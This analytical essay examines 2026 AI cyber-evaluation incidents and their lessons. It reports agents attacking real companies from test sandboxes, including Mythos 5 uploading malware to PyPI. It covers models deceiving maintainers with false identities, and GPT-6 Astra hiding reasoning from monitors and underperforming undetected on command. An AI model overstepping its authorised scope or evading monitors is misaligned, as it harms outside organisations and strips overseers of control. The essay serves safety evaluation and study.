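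Even with full internet access, an agent lacks some of what a real attacker has. A fictional company has no employees to deceive or suppliers to compromise, and evaluators cannot let agents attack those of a real company. Live internet access therefore improves the test of research and technical skill but adds almost nothing to the test of attacks through people. Agents that try such attacks will either find nobody or, like Mythos 5, find a bystander. Removing full access weakens the upper bound, but by less than AISI's comparison with a human attacker implies.

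| Design | What it preserves | What it leaves unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | Tools, research and outside servers | Attacks through the target's own staff and suppliers |
| Allowlist | Tools and approved reference material | Research on other sites, outside servers and contact with people |
| Simulated internet | Attacks through staged people and suppliers | How real people would respond, and the variety of the real internet |
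| Live monitoring | Normal conditions until the monitor steps in | What the agent would have gone on to achieve |

*AI Security Incident Case* (2026), an analysis by the security company NSFOCUS, recommends an allowlist, which limits agents to approved sites. A simple list of sites might not have prevented this incident, because the agent found its victims on GitHub, which is also an obvious place to download tools. AISI would have had to let agents read GitHub without posting there, or give them a private copy of the tools they needed. Even a private copy needs protection, since OpenAI's agents used an internal package server as a message board and as a way onto the internet.

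A simulated internet is more expensive to build, but it is the only one of the four designs that can safely measure the attack Mythos 5 attempted. Evaluators could connect the fictional company to a fictional software project and have language models play its maintainers. An agent that deceived the maintainers could then reach the flag. AISI later used full simulation to study supply-chain attacks by GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model.

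The test would overstate the danger if the simulated maintainers approved any plausible change, but if they were as careful as Demir, it might understate what an agent could achieve against less attentive people. An agent might also notice that the websites were fake and behave differently. Mythos 5 questioned whether its surroundings were real even when it was using the actual internet.

Live monitoring can be combined with any of these designs. A monitor in a hacking test can't block every attack, because attacking is the task, so it has to check each attack's target. Checking targets would have been easier here than judging the agent's intent, since the real projects were plainly outside the range. But stopping a run, like discarding one for cheating, means nobody learns how it would have ended.

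In a hypothetical test, a model makes 43 independent runs, of which a monitor stops 9 and the other 34 fail. Counting the stopped runs as failures gives an upper limit of about 7% on the model's success rate at 95% confidence, and excluding them raises the limit only to about 8%. But if all 9 would have succeeded, the limit would be about a third. The monitor makes the test safer, but the evaluator cannot defend the 7% limit without an argument about how the stopped runs would have ended. One remedy is to block the forbidden action, tell the agent that the action is out of scope, and let the run continue.

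Experts disagreed about AISI's original choice. Willison was surprised that the agents had no network restrictions, but not that they attacked real targets. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, but thought purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, made the same point about monitoring more bluntly.

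Hobbhahn's defence would be convincing for a test of what models do with open internet access, since AISI could not have learned that by withholding access. But AISI was comparing two ranges, and the agents needed the internet mainly for tools. An allowlist with live monitoring would have met that need. If AISI also wanted to measure social engineering, it could have used simulated people in a separate test.

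### What AISI changed

AISI now requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It says it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. It also planned to have a separate model check each action before the action is carried out, and to confirm that tasks are correctly specified and can be solved by the intended route.

Checking whether a task is solvable is the most useful measure for interpreting the scores, because an agent's failure is stronger evidence of a limit on its capability if AISI knows that the task has a permitted solution. Network controls and monitoring protect outsiders, but they also remove some of the conditions that an upper bound on capability depends on.

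An unnamed source told Axios that the companies involved in recent tests had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for evaluations with internet access (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). In August, OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on scope with outside testers and how it assesses their requests for internet access or lowered safeguards.

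AISI also began auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour. iTnews reports that the audit covers around 40,000 transcripts with close to four million messages, an average of about 100 each. The 122 runs from July contained more than 212,000 messages, an average of over 1,700 each. Most of the older runs were therefore probably much shorter, which gave agents less time to get stuck and start looking outside the test. A low rate of such behaviour in the audit would be reassuring about short tests but weak evidence about long cyber ranges.

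AISI also planned an independent review by METR, though the two organisations had not settled its scope in August. Reviewers with access to Mythos 5's unsummarised reasoning could look for better evidence of whether the agent thought the developers were real. Comparing the runs that had correct prompts with those that had faulty ones would also help, although 43 runs of Mythos 5 may be too few to show whether the fault made a difference.

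## Tests that reached real companies by mistake

AISI knew that its agents were online, but Irregular, a security company that tests models for the large AI developers, did not know that some of its own were. Several of its test environments had been left connected to the internet by mistake, and in 2026 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google used these connections to get into the systems of real organisations.

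### A fictional company with a real website

In the simplest case, an OpenAI model had to find hidden information in a simulated network. It was told that it had no internet access. The fictional target's name happened to match a real domain, and the model attacked the real website. OpenAI believes that the model mistook the site for part of the simulation, exploited a basic flaw, and then operated the site with credentials it had found. OpenAI does not say which model this was, when the run took place, or whether the model ever noticed its mistake. The company learned of the attack from Irregular on 29 July and disclosed it on 4 August.

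Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the test was meant to show whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get at sensitive data in a production database. The instructions gave the target's name and its addresses inside the simulated network. Nearly all runs stayed inside that network, but in a handful the model targeted the real domain, usually after hundreds of turns. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Models from several of its customers attacked this same site, so the companies' disclosures partly overlap.

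It is less clear whether the internet connection was intentional. OpenAI calls it a misconfiguration, but a source told Axios that the sandbox had internet access for realism.

### Anthropic's four incidents

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into three organisations during Irregular's tests, the earliest in April. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where the models could look for the flag.

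Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the test's fictional target. In four runs, it took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Each time, it recognised that the system was real but continued the attack.

Claude Mythos 5 found a document telling the fictional company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist. It published malware under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Early in the run, it had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, but it then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated.

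The third model was an internal research model whose target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model searched for the target online, broke into unrelated systems, and stopped when it recognised a real company.

In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after failing to abort its task.

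Nobody noticed the incidents while they were happening. Anthropic began searching its logs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, and found the first three incidents the next day. Two of the three affected organisations had not detected the attacks, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. Irregular says existing monitoring tools also flag most of the attacks that the tests permit.

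### Google and Meta

Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. According to NDTV Profit's *Google Joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta In Disclosing AI Hacks*, Gemini guessed a password at a company with the same name as its fictional target. It entered the other two with credentials it found in public code repositories. Irregular told the developers concerned in late July, so discovery took about two months. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports Google's position that it had not announced the breaches itself because its safety checks had worked as intended.

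Heather Adkins, a Google vice-president, said the model stopped in all three cases. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* adds that it stopped when it realised the companies were real, but Adkins gives no reason in the statement NDTV Profit quotes. A model might also stop because it found nothing useful, which would not show restraint.

Meta disclosed a case from Irregular's tests before Google did. According to ETV Bharat, Meta says its model neither escaped a secure environment nor carried out an advanced attack. The same could be said of OpenAI's model, so Meta's statement doesn't show how its model behaved once it was online.

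| Model | What it reached | When the target looked real | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model | Website with the fictional target's name | OpenAI does not say | OpenAI learned on 29 July |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Company with the fictional target's name | Continued in all four runs | 24 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | PyPI and a security company's database | Decided that it was simulated | 24 July |
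| Anthropic research model | Unrelated companies' systems | Stopped, after breaking in | 24 July |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Third-party systems | Only a preliminary assessment | August, for a run in January |
| Gemini | Three companies' systems | Stopped, according to Google | Late July, for runs in May |

### Broken rules, false descriptions and ignored evidence

Press reports tended not to distinguish between these cases. Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that Claude "broke out" of its test environment, although Anthropic describes the path out as open. ETV Bharat contrasted Gemini with a Claude model that did not stop, but three Claude models had each reacted differently. Knowing what each model had been forbidden to do and what it had reason to believe helps in interpreting its behavior.

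When a model breaks a rule it understands, that is evidence about its propensities. OpenAI's agents did this at Hugging Face, which many of them had recognised as out of scope. The Claude models had no such rule to break, because none of the four prompts said which systems were in scope, and telling a model that it has no internet access does not forbid it from using the internet.

If that description is false, the model may attack a real company while believing it is part of the test. Such an attack shows that the evaluator built the test badly, but not whether the model would attack a company it knew to be real. The OpenAI case is an example of this, at least by OpenAI's account.

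Once a model has good evidence that its target is real, the false description no longer adequately excuses continuing the attack. Continuing is then evidence about the model's propensity, as it was with Opus 4.7. The attack could still be permitted, since companies hire people to attack their systems. Opus 4.7 assumed that the real company was part of the exercise, and its main fault was that it never checked. When Anthropic replayed parts of the runs with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

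Mythos 5 is the hardest case to classify. In July, Anthropic thought all three incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, largely because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September, after replaying the PyPI run from chosen points and editing what the model saw. In replays from just before the model committed to uploading the malware, stronger signs of a real internet raised the share in which it noted that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays, with or without those signs, which suggests that the false description was not driving its behaviour.

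Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload in 22% of replays. Mythos 5 therefore seems willing to attack targets it has good reason to suspect are real, but not those it knows for certain are real. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was aware of misleading anyone in its reasoning.

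The research model's decision to stop looks less reassuring after similar experiments. In July, Anthropic had cautiously taken it as a sign that newer models behave better. But when Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model had recognised the real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every further stretch of ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance of stopping within 120 actions would be

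1 − 0.945^12 ≈ 49%

Anthropic thinks the decisions may be correlated, in which case the model might continue indefinitely. Allowing the model to end a task that a fault had made impossible had a much larger effect. When the instructions permitted this, the model always ended the task within four turns of finding its target gone.

Anthropic suggested in July that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept the models off the internet. Its later tests on Mythos 5 partly support this. A reminder to touch only the named systems stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. A rule at the start of a run might work better than these results suggest, because the model would read it before committing to a plan, but it would have to keep working for hundreds of turns.

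### Why the incident counts are not propensities

The six runs are about one in 23,500 of the 141,006 that Anthropic first searched. That rate is not a good estimate of the chance that Claude attacks a real company, because in most of those runs the model probably never faced a situation where its intended target was out of reach and a real one was available. When Anthropic deliberately created such a situation, in a task with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, always after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

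Opus 4.7's four runs are on record because the model attacked somebody. A run in which it reached the internet, noticed that the company was real and stopped would not count as an incident, so the four runs don't show that the model always continues. To estimate how often a model ignores such evidence, an evaluator has to count every run in which the evidence appeared.

The official definition of an incident does not separate these cases either. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of voluntary US guidelines from NIST, NSA and CISA, covers significant actions that nobody instructed the agent to take and that compromise its operator's explicit or implicit controls. This definition is sensible for deciding what to report, since the victim suffers the same harm whatever the model believed. But a count of incidents based on it would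 mix those caused by flawed tests with those caused by model misbehavior.

### What a break-in at an easy target proves

The successful attacks on live systems showed that the models' hacking skills can work outside a simulation, something people often doubt about hacking tests. They set only a modest lower bound on the models' capability, because the targets were weak. Irregular says the site in its test lacked several common protections and that most leading models could easily exploit it. Anthropic's models relied on weak passwords and similar basic openings and found no complex flaws. Several models attacked the same site, so their successes are not independent evidence about companies in general.

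The PyPI attack demonstrates more capability. To publish the package, Mythos 5 needed a PyPI account, which required an email address, and most email providers required a phone number. It failed to get a phone number, found a provider that did not require one, and later used credentials it had not expected to receive. These steps set a lower bound on the model's persistence and planning. The attack is weaker evidence that the model can compromise an ordinary business, because Anthropic believes that all 15 affected systems belonged to security vendors, which install new packages to inspect them. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

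SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that the model solved the challenge this way, but according to Anthropic, the session timed out while the model was preparing another malicious package. If so, the run would count as a failure, even though the model had entered a real company's database.

Failures in these environments are poor evidence for an upper bound on capability. The research model lost its target to an automatic shutdown, and Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target before it turned to the real one. Both then spent effort on systems that could not have held the flag. The tests also don't fairly measure what the models can do online, even though the connection was open. A model that believes it has no internet access has little reason to look up a newly published flaw or rent a server, so the Conditions premise fails for any claim about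 attackers who would do both.

### Which earlier results need checking

The attacks on real companies were too rare to change an average score, but the faulty environments could have changed it because they may have affected many runs without such attacks. An agent might have failed because its target was unreachable, or passed because it found help online.

The blogger onyxdigital, in *It was in the system card*, quotes Anthropic's results on nine challenges from CyScenarioBench, Irregular's benchmark for attacks with several dependent stages. Mythos 5 solved 47.0% on average. There is no evidence that the fault affected this benchmark, but the figures illustrate how much one faulty environment could change an average. If a fault had made Mythos 5 fail one of the nine challenges every time, its average on the other eight would be 53%. If help from the internet had let it pass that challenge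 every time, its average on the other eight would be 40%.

Irregular traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic says that its first three incidents each involved a different scenario. If Anthropic is right, checking and correcting the results from one scenario would not be enough.

The question matters beyond 2026 because developers have used Irregular's tests to support claims that their models cannot do certain things. In an earlier evaluation of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Irregular concluded that the models did not pose a significant risk as hacking tools, partly because they could not solve its hard challenges. There is no sign that the fault affected those tests, but to rule it out, Irregular would need to know how it had configured the environment for every run. The SC Media commentary proposes recording, for each evaluation, the version, the configuration and who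 approved it, which would make such checks possible.

Searching old logs is a less dependable substitute. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident because it overlooked a set of transcripts that also had internet access. Its second search covered about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of a connection. It found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is encouraging, but a search that catches only 47% of such cases would still find all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic also found that monitors reading the models' reasoning would have missed the PyPI attack, because they too accepted Mythos 5's argument that everything was simulated.

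Outsiders have had little information to check. The Record reported criticism that Irregular's account lacked details that AISI had given about its own incident, such as which models were involved and when the problem was detected. Irregular said its audit was ongoing and promised a white paper on running these tests safely. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. Neither the white paper nor any results from the audit or investigation seem to have been published by early December 2026. The most useful figure they could provide for assessing capability claims is the number of past runs, successful or not, that took place in a faulty environment.

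## GPT-6 Astra: whether better behaviour in tests makes their limits firmer

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked outsiders and produced scores that were hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September 2026, seemed to improve in both respects. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Astra never attacked anything outside its task, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in about half its runs. If an agent keeps to its task, its failures should be better evidence of its limits, because evaluators don't have to guess what it could have done had it not put effort into shortcuts. But Astra did attack outsiders in AISI's simulations, and its reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, which makes it harder to check whether it really tried.

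### The honeypot test

OpenAI built its new test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second flag in a decoy system, or honeypot. The honeypot was part of the software around the task, and agents were not permitted to attack it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), one honeypot was an internal registry of Python packages with a flaw that let an ordinary user become an administrator. Stealing its flag took about as much skill as solving an easier ExploitGym task, so an agent stuck on a nearly impossible task had a simpler way to get a flag.

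At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on a honeypot in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. Astra's rate was also zero in OpenAI's other published results, but Sol's varied. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48% for Sol, a figure that does not appear in the system card. *Path to Astra* (2026), a safety update OpenAI published two days before the launch, gives 56%. OpenAI does not explain the difference. The 48% might cover only successful attacks, since in a re-run that OpenAI published on 22 September, Sol attempted an attack in 59.6% of runs and succeeded in 53.0%.

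That zero measures propensity. In a separate experiment on monitoring, OpenAI told Astra to attack a honeypot, and it succeeded.

Astra's restraint does make its failures on these tasks better evidence of its limits than Sol's failures are of Sol's. Astra captured the assigned flag in 1.3% of runs and failed the rest without touching the honeypot, while Sol spent part of its budget on the honeypot in more than half of its runs. Astra's few legitimate solutions also show that at least some of the tasks are possible. OpenAI has also improved its scoring. The updated ExploitGym keeps agents offline and uses a second model to check that each flag came from the intended flaw, which OpenAI had not turned on in July.

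Astra's gains were less complete in other tests.

| OpenAI's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking a honeypot | 55.4% | 0% |
| Obeying harmful instructions found on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Working around a warning or an access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Causing unintended harm in office software | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

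The rate fell to zero in the two tests that most resemble the July incident, and by a factor of two to three in the others. OpenAI denies building training environments to target the honeypot test, though it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. The effect of those penalties may have carried over best to situations that look like a hacking test. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that finding no failures in these tests does not show that the model is reliable elsewhere.

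### A second test of scope, with a different answer

AISI put Astra in a simulated hacking evaluation where earlier attempts had failed and an internet connection seemed to be open by accident. Other language models wrote the response to every action Astra took, so nothing in it was real. In some runs, Astra contributed malicious code to a software project that had nothing to do with the challenge. It also created false identities to deceive the developers, and sometimes made honest contributions first to win their trust. Mythos 5 had used similar methods against real developers in July.

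OpenAI reports AISI's results in the system card. Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when the instructions more explicitly disallowed internet access. The 95% Wilson confidence intervals are 9.5% to 15% and 0.1% to 1.4%, so the change in wording almost certainly made a difference.

The Next Web reported different figures from AISI on 28 September. With OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, a pre-release version of Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack on an out-of-scope target in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. This rate covers completed attacks, while the 60 runs seem to include any in which Astra behaved this way. Completed attacks should be rarer, so the higher 29.2% figure must come from other runs or a different way of counting. Neither figure measures how often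 Astra attacks outsiders in general.

The two models also change places. Sol did far worse than Astra with the honeypots, but Astra did worse than Sol in AISI's simulation. Skill may account for part of this, because

rate of completed attacks = share of runs with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

Suppose both models attempted an attack in 35% of runs, and Astra succeeded in 83% of its attempts but Sol in 18%. Astra would complete attacks in 29% of runs and Sol in 6%, even though their propensity to attack was the same. To compare propensities, AISI would have to report attempts separately from completed attacks, as OpenAI did in its re-run.

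Differences in the instructions help to explain why Astra scored 0% in one test and 12% in another. ExploitGym's instructions include a warning that any route other than the specified flaw will fail, so the honeypot looks useless as well as improper. AISI's first version was ambiguous about internet access, so an attack through the internet might have seemed a valid solution. Once AISI ruled the internet out, Astra's rate fell nearly to its level in the honeypot test. Astra therefore seems to respect most stated limits but to be much less dependable about limits it has to infer. It still broke some stated limits, working around warnings and restrictions in 19% of OpenAI's runs.

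In a subset of runs that were more likely to lead to attacks, Astra's reasoning addressed scope every time. It often tried to get the user's permission (81%), but sometimes (27%) it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, including some it had identified as automated.

OpenAI found a milder form of this weakness in dots, a product it launched on 29 September in which Astra works continuously on a user's behalf. In one test, the limits of the agent's authority often changed from task to task without the user saying so. Astra overstepped them in 8.6% of samples with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten. OpenAI rated none of these violations as severe, but the increase suggests that a low violation rate on short tests may not hold for an agent that works for days.

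### What the capability tests could rule out

OpenAI's safety framework rates a model's hacking capability as Critical if, without human help, the model can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it "cannot rule out" that Astra was at this level, and concluded on 1 September that it was.

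Benchmarks contributed less to this decision than one might expect from their scores. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where a model has to exploit known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, but OpenAI thinks memory may have inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published flaw, and exploited that instead. OpenAI then built a version of the benchmark from flaws published after Astra's knowledge cutoff. At launch, OpenAI reported success rates on this version of 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for Sol.

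The strongest evidence came from attacks on real software. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, web access and up to 64 sub-agents, and did not allow the supervising experts to offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account in less than 12 hours.

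Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, which use real software and hardware, and Sol solved 34. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top category, Elite, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

If OpenAI and Irregular mean roughly the same thing by "hardened", OpenAI's browser attack shows that Astra can succeed against hardened targets, though someone who had seen only Irregular's tests might have concluded otherwise. The results may differ because Irregular tested without public internet access, while OpenAI gave Astra web access and a large team of sub-agents.

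The Elite failures are weak evidence of a ceiling for two other reasons. Seven failures in seven are compatible with a true success rate of up to 35%, by the exact formula for a run of failures. Irregular also assigned the categories by predicting how difficult each challenge would be, and the models' results do not match those predictions.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
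| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. If predicted difficulty is such a poor guide to how these models perform, Astra's failure on the Elite challenges does not show that it had reached the limit of its ability.

### Treating a threshold as reached

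"Cannot rule out", "reached" and "not reached" require different amounts of evidence. A successful attack can be enough for "reached", since it sets a lower bound on the model's capability. Deciding this still takes some judgement, because the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI describes its attacks on a browser and an operating system in the most detail.

Treating the threshold as reached requires less evidence, because it is a decision about precautions and not a finding about the model. If p is the probability that the model has reached the threshold, H the harm of going without the safeguards it would then need, and C the cost of applying them unnecessarily, precaution is worthwhile when

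p × H > C, or p > C / H

If the harm would be 50 times as great as the burden of precautions, a 2% chance of it is enough to justify them. Even an evaluation with many doubtful runs can therefore justify precautions if it leaves open a modest probability of harm. OpenAI was in roughly this position on 7 August.

An evaluator needs all five premises to conclude that a model has not reached the threshold. OpenAI describes its capability evaluations as a lower bound, yet it also uses them to conclude that a model falls below a threshold. It treats Astra's biological capability as High but not Critical because Astra missed the chosen mark on all four tests that OpenAI now uses for the Critical level. OpenAI partly allowed for weak elicitation by also testing versions of the model that do not refuse dangerous requests. On tests for the High level, it counts refusals as correct answers, which raised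 one of Astra's scores from 63% to 90%. Both adjustments guard against refusals, but not against tasks that miss a relevant skill or models that underperform for another reason.

A low score can mean little, as one biological test that OpenAI is retiring shows. In each task, exactly one of five candidate proteins bound to a target, but the model was not told how many did. Astra scored 0.0%, below Sol's 7.6%. If the score is the share of tasks answered correctly, naming one protein at random would have scored about 20%. OpenAI also found that some interim versions of the model had worked out from a variable name in the test environment that only one protein was correct.

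A conclusion that one model lacks a capability can also be carried over to the next. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra, below Critical in hacking, and noted that it did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had also rated GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical, reporting that it could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets in tests. Yet some of the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on GPT-5.6 Sol. People can reasonably disagree about whether Hugging Face was a hardened target, but the intrusion shows that the earlier tests missed what GPT-5.6 Sol could do as part of a group. OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Sol has the same gap unless OpenAI has tested the new model in groups.

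### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, limits what OpenAI can conclude from Astra's good behaviour. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, its results poorly predict how it will behave in ordinary work. Evaluation awareness can also make behaviour in tests worse, since a model that thinks its surroundings are fake may treat an attack as harmless.

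Astra mentions more often than earlier models did that it is being tested. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to agents, with another model simulating the tools' responses. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these runs and Sol in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. The simulation appears to have been fairly realistic. A judge asked to pick the real run out of a pair chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, and perfect imitation would give 50%. When OpenAI left out the tasks on which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still showed about 57% less serious misbehaviour than Sol. Stated awareness of being tested therefore does not explain the improvement in coding work.

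The problem was greater in tests by Apollo Research, where Astra mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at maximum reasoning effort. Apollo found little misbehaviour. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But because of Astra's high awareness of being evaluated and the limited testing time of three days, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

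Awareness matters most when the observed rate is zero. Suppose that a model makes n runs without misbehaving, that it recognises the test in a share a of them, and that it would always behave well in those. Only the remaining runs count as evidence, so the 95% upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour when it does not suspect a test is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1 / (n(1 − a)))

OpenAI reports that Sol solved 0.3% of the tasks legitimately in the September re-run of the honeypot test, which implies at least 286 runs. If Astra had 300 independent runs, the limit would be as follows.

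| Runs in which the model recognises the test | Runs that count | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 1.0% |
| 50% | 150 | 2.0% |
| 90% | 30 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 3 | 63% |

Moderate test awareness only slightly weakens the evidence from a result of zero misbehaviour, which becomes nearly uninformative only if the model almost always recognises the test. But evaluators don't know how often it does. OpenAI estimates awareness from what a model writes in its reasoning, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In the honeypot test, Astra often wondered whether its task was intentionally impossible. Sol's reasoning had also touched on how the honeypot was constructed, yet Sol attacked it in more than half of its runs.

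Awareness may have had the opposite effect in AISI's simulation. Astra often considered whether the environment was fake, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in it. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the targets were simulated, the 12% would be much weaker evidence of a danger to real projects. AISI was running further experiments to find out. It also pointed out that other companies' models had attacked real environments after wrongly describing them as simulated. A model that attacks whenever it believes its targets are fake would also attack real targets that it mistook for fake ones.

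### Better training or better concealment

Before Astra came out, METR argued in its report on Sol that Sol's misbehaviour was partly reassuring because evaluators could see it. It worried that if such misbehaviour disappeared from a later model, that model might be concealing it better. Astra's results are consistent with better concealment, but they are also consistent with the simpler explanation that OpenAI's training worked.

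OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model, acknowledges that Astra is better aligned than Sol and harder to monitor. Astra has much more control over its written reasoning. On problems for which the models wrote between 750 and 1,250 tokens of reasoning, it followed instructions about the form or content of that reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. It can also solve harder problems without written reasoning. AISI estimates that Astra can solve half of the maths problems that take a person 30.9 minutes this way, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol, though Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Astra usually succeeded when OpenAI instructed it to underperform on capability tests without being detected.

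Another experiment suggests that Astra can hide its reasoning without being asked to. OpenAI told it to attack a honeypot and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Astra then wrote much less reasoning, and none at all for a few of its successful attacks. A monitor that saw only the reasoning missed many attacks that it would otherwise have caught. GPT-6 Sol did not react this way.

However, hidden reasoning cannot explain why Astra made no attacks in the honeypot test. An attack shows up in the agent's actions, whatever it writes, and a monitor that could see Astra's actions caught every attack that OpenAI had told Astra to make. Astra therefore did leave the honeypots alone, either because training had changed its behaviour or because it suspected a test. Training might also have succeeded only narrowly, teaching Astra to avoid shortcuts in hacking tests but not to respect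 other people's systems in general.

These explanations predict different results in further experiments.

| Experiment | Training worked broadly | Training worked narrowly | Restraint under suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tests unlike the July incident | Little misbehaviour | Much more misbehaviour | Little, if Astra suspects a test |
| The honeypot test with fewer signs of a test | No change | No change | Misbehaviour returns |
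| Ordinary use, judged by actions | Little misbehaviour | Misbehaviour in unfamiliar situations | More than in tests |

The evidence so far fits narrow training best. Astra's largest gains came in the tests closest to the July incident, and AISI found many attacks in a situation where nobody had stated the limits. The idea that Astra holds back when it suspects a test does not explain AISI's result well, since Astra often suspected a simulation there and attacked anyway. But OpenAI built two of the tests after training had finished, and Astra did better in both. In the test for working around warnings, Astra's rate fell from 64% to 19%. In the other, a second model vetoes an agent's unsafe commands. Sol tried to get around the veto in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. At least some of what Astra learned therefore carried over to new situations.

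The second experiment in the table would be the most useful, and evaluators know how to run it. Anthropic did something similar with Mythos 5 when it replayed a run and edited the clues about whether the internet was real. If OpenAI replayed the honeypot test with weaker and stronger signs of a test, and Astra's rate stayed at zero in every version, suspicion of being tested would become a much less likely explanation. OpenAI also now monitors Astra's actions in most of its products, so it could compare the rate of serious misbehaviour in ordinary use with the 0.063% in its simulation.

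Even if Astra stayed within the scope of its tests, that would not show it was trying its hardest on capability tests, because an agent can respect every limit and still do poor work. Transformer reports that Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, is very worried that Astra is already holding back on safety-related tasks it dislikes. In a test without any prompting, AISI found no instance of Astra sabotaging AI safety research and very few refusals to help with it. This is only weak evidence against Williams's concern, because obvious sabotage is easier to detect than a slight reduction in effort.

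Astra's restraint therefore strengthens the Scoring premise and part of the Effort premise, because it removes the shortcuts that made Sol's results hard to interpret. It also leaves evaluators with less evidence on the rest of the Effort premise. They could see Sol abandon a task to attack something else, but they would have no such sign if a model stayed on the task and did less than it could.

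### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, within a month of Astra's release, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The next version of a model that had scored zero on OpenAI's main test of scope was thus not dependable enough to release. Further training may have weakened what Astra had learned. OpenAI believes that training had earlier rewarded its research model for getting around restrictions. Or the internal tests may have covered situations that the tests of Astra had missed, and Astra might have failed them too. Running the same tests on both versions would show which explanation is right. By METR's reasoning, the failure is also mildly encouraging, because OpenAI's tests could still catch a model that oversteps.

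OpenAI's models did well again in December, when GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's comparison. That rate covers only cheating on Gray Swan's own tasks, so it doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra would leave outsiders alone without being told to. Repeating AISI's simulation with the original instructions would test that directly.

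## Experiments on drawing out full capability

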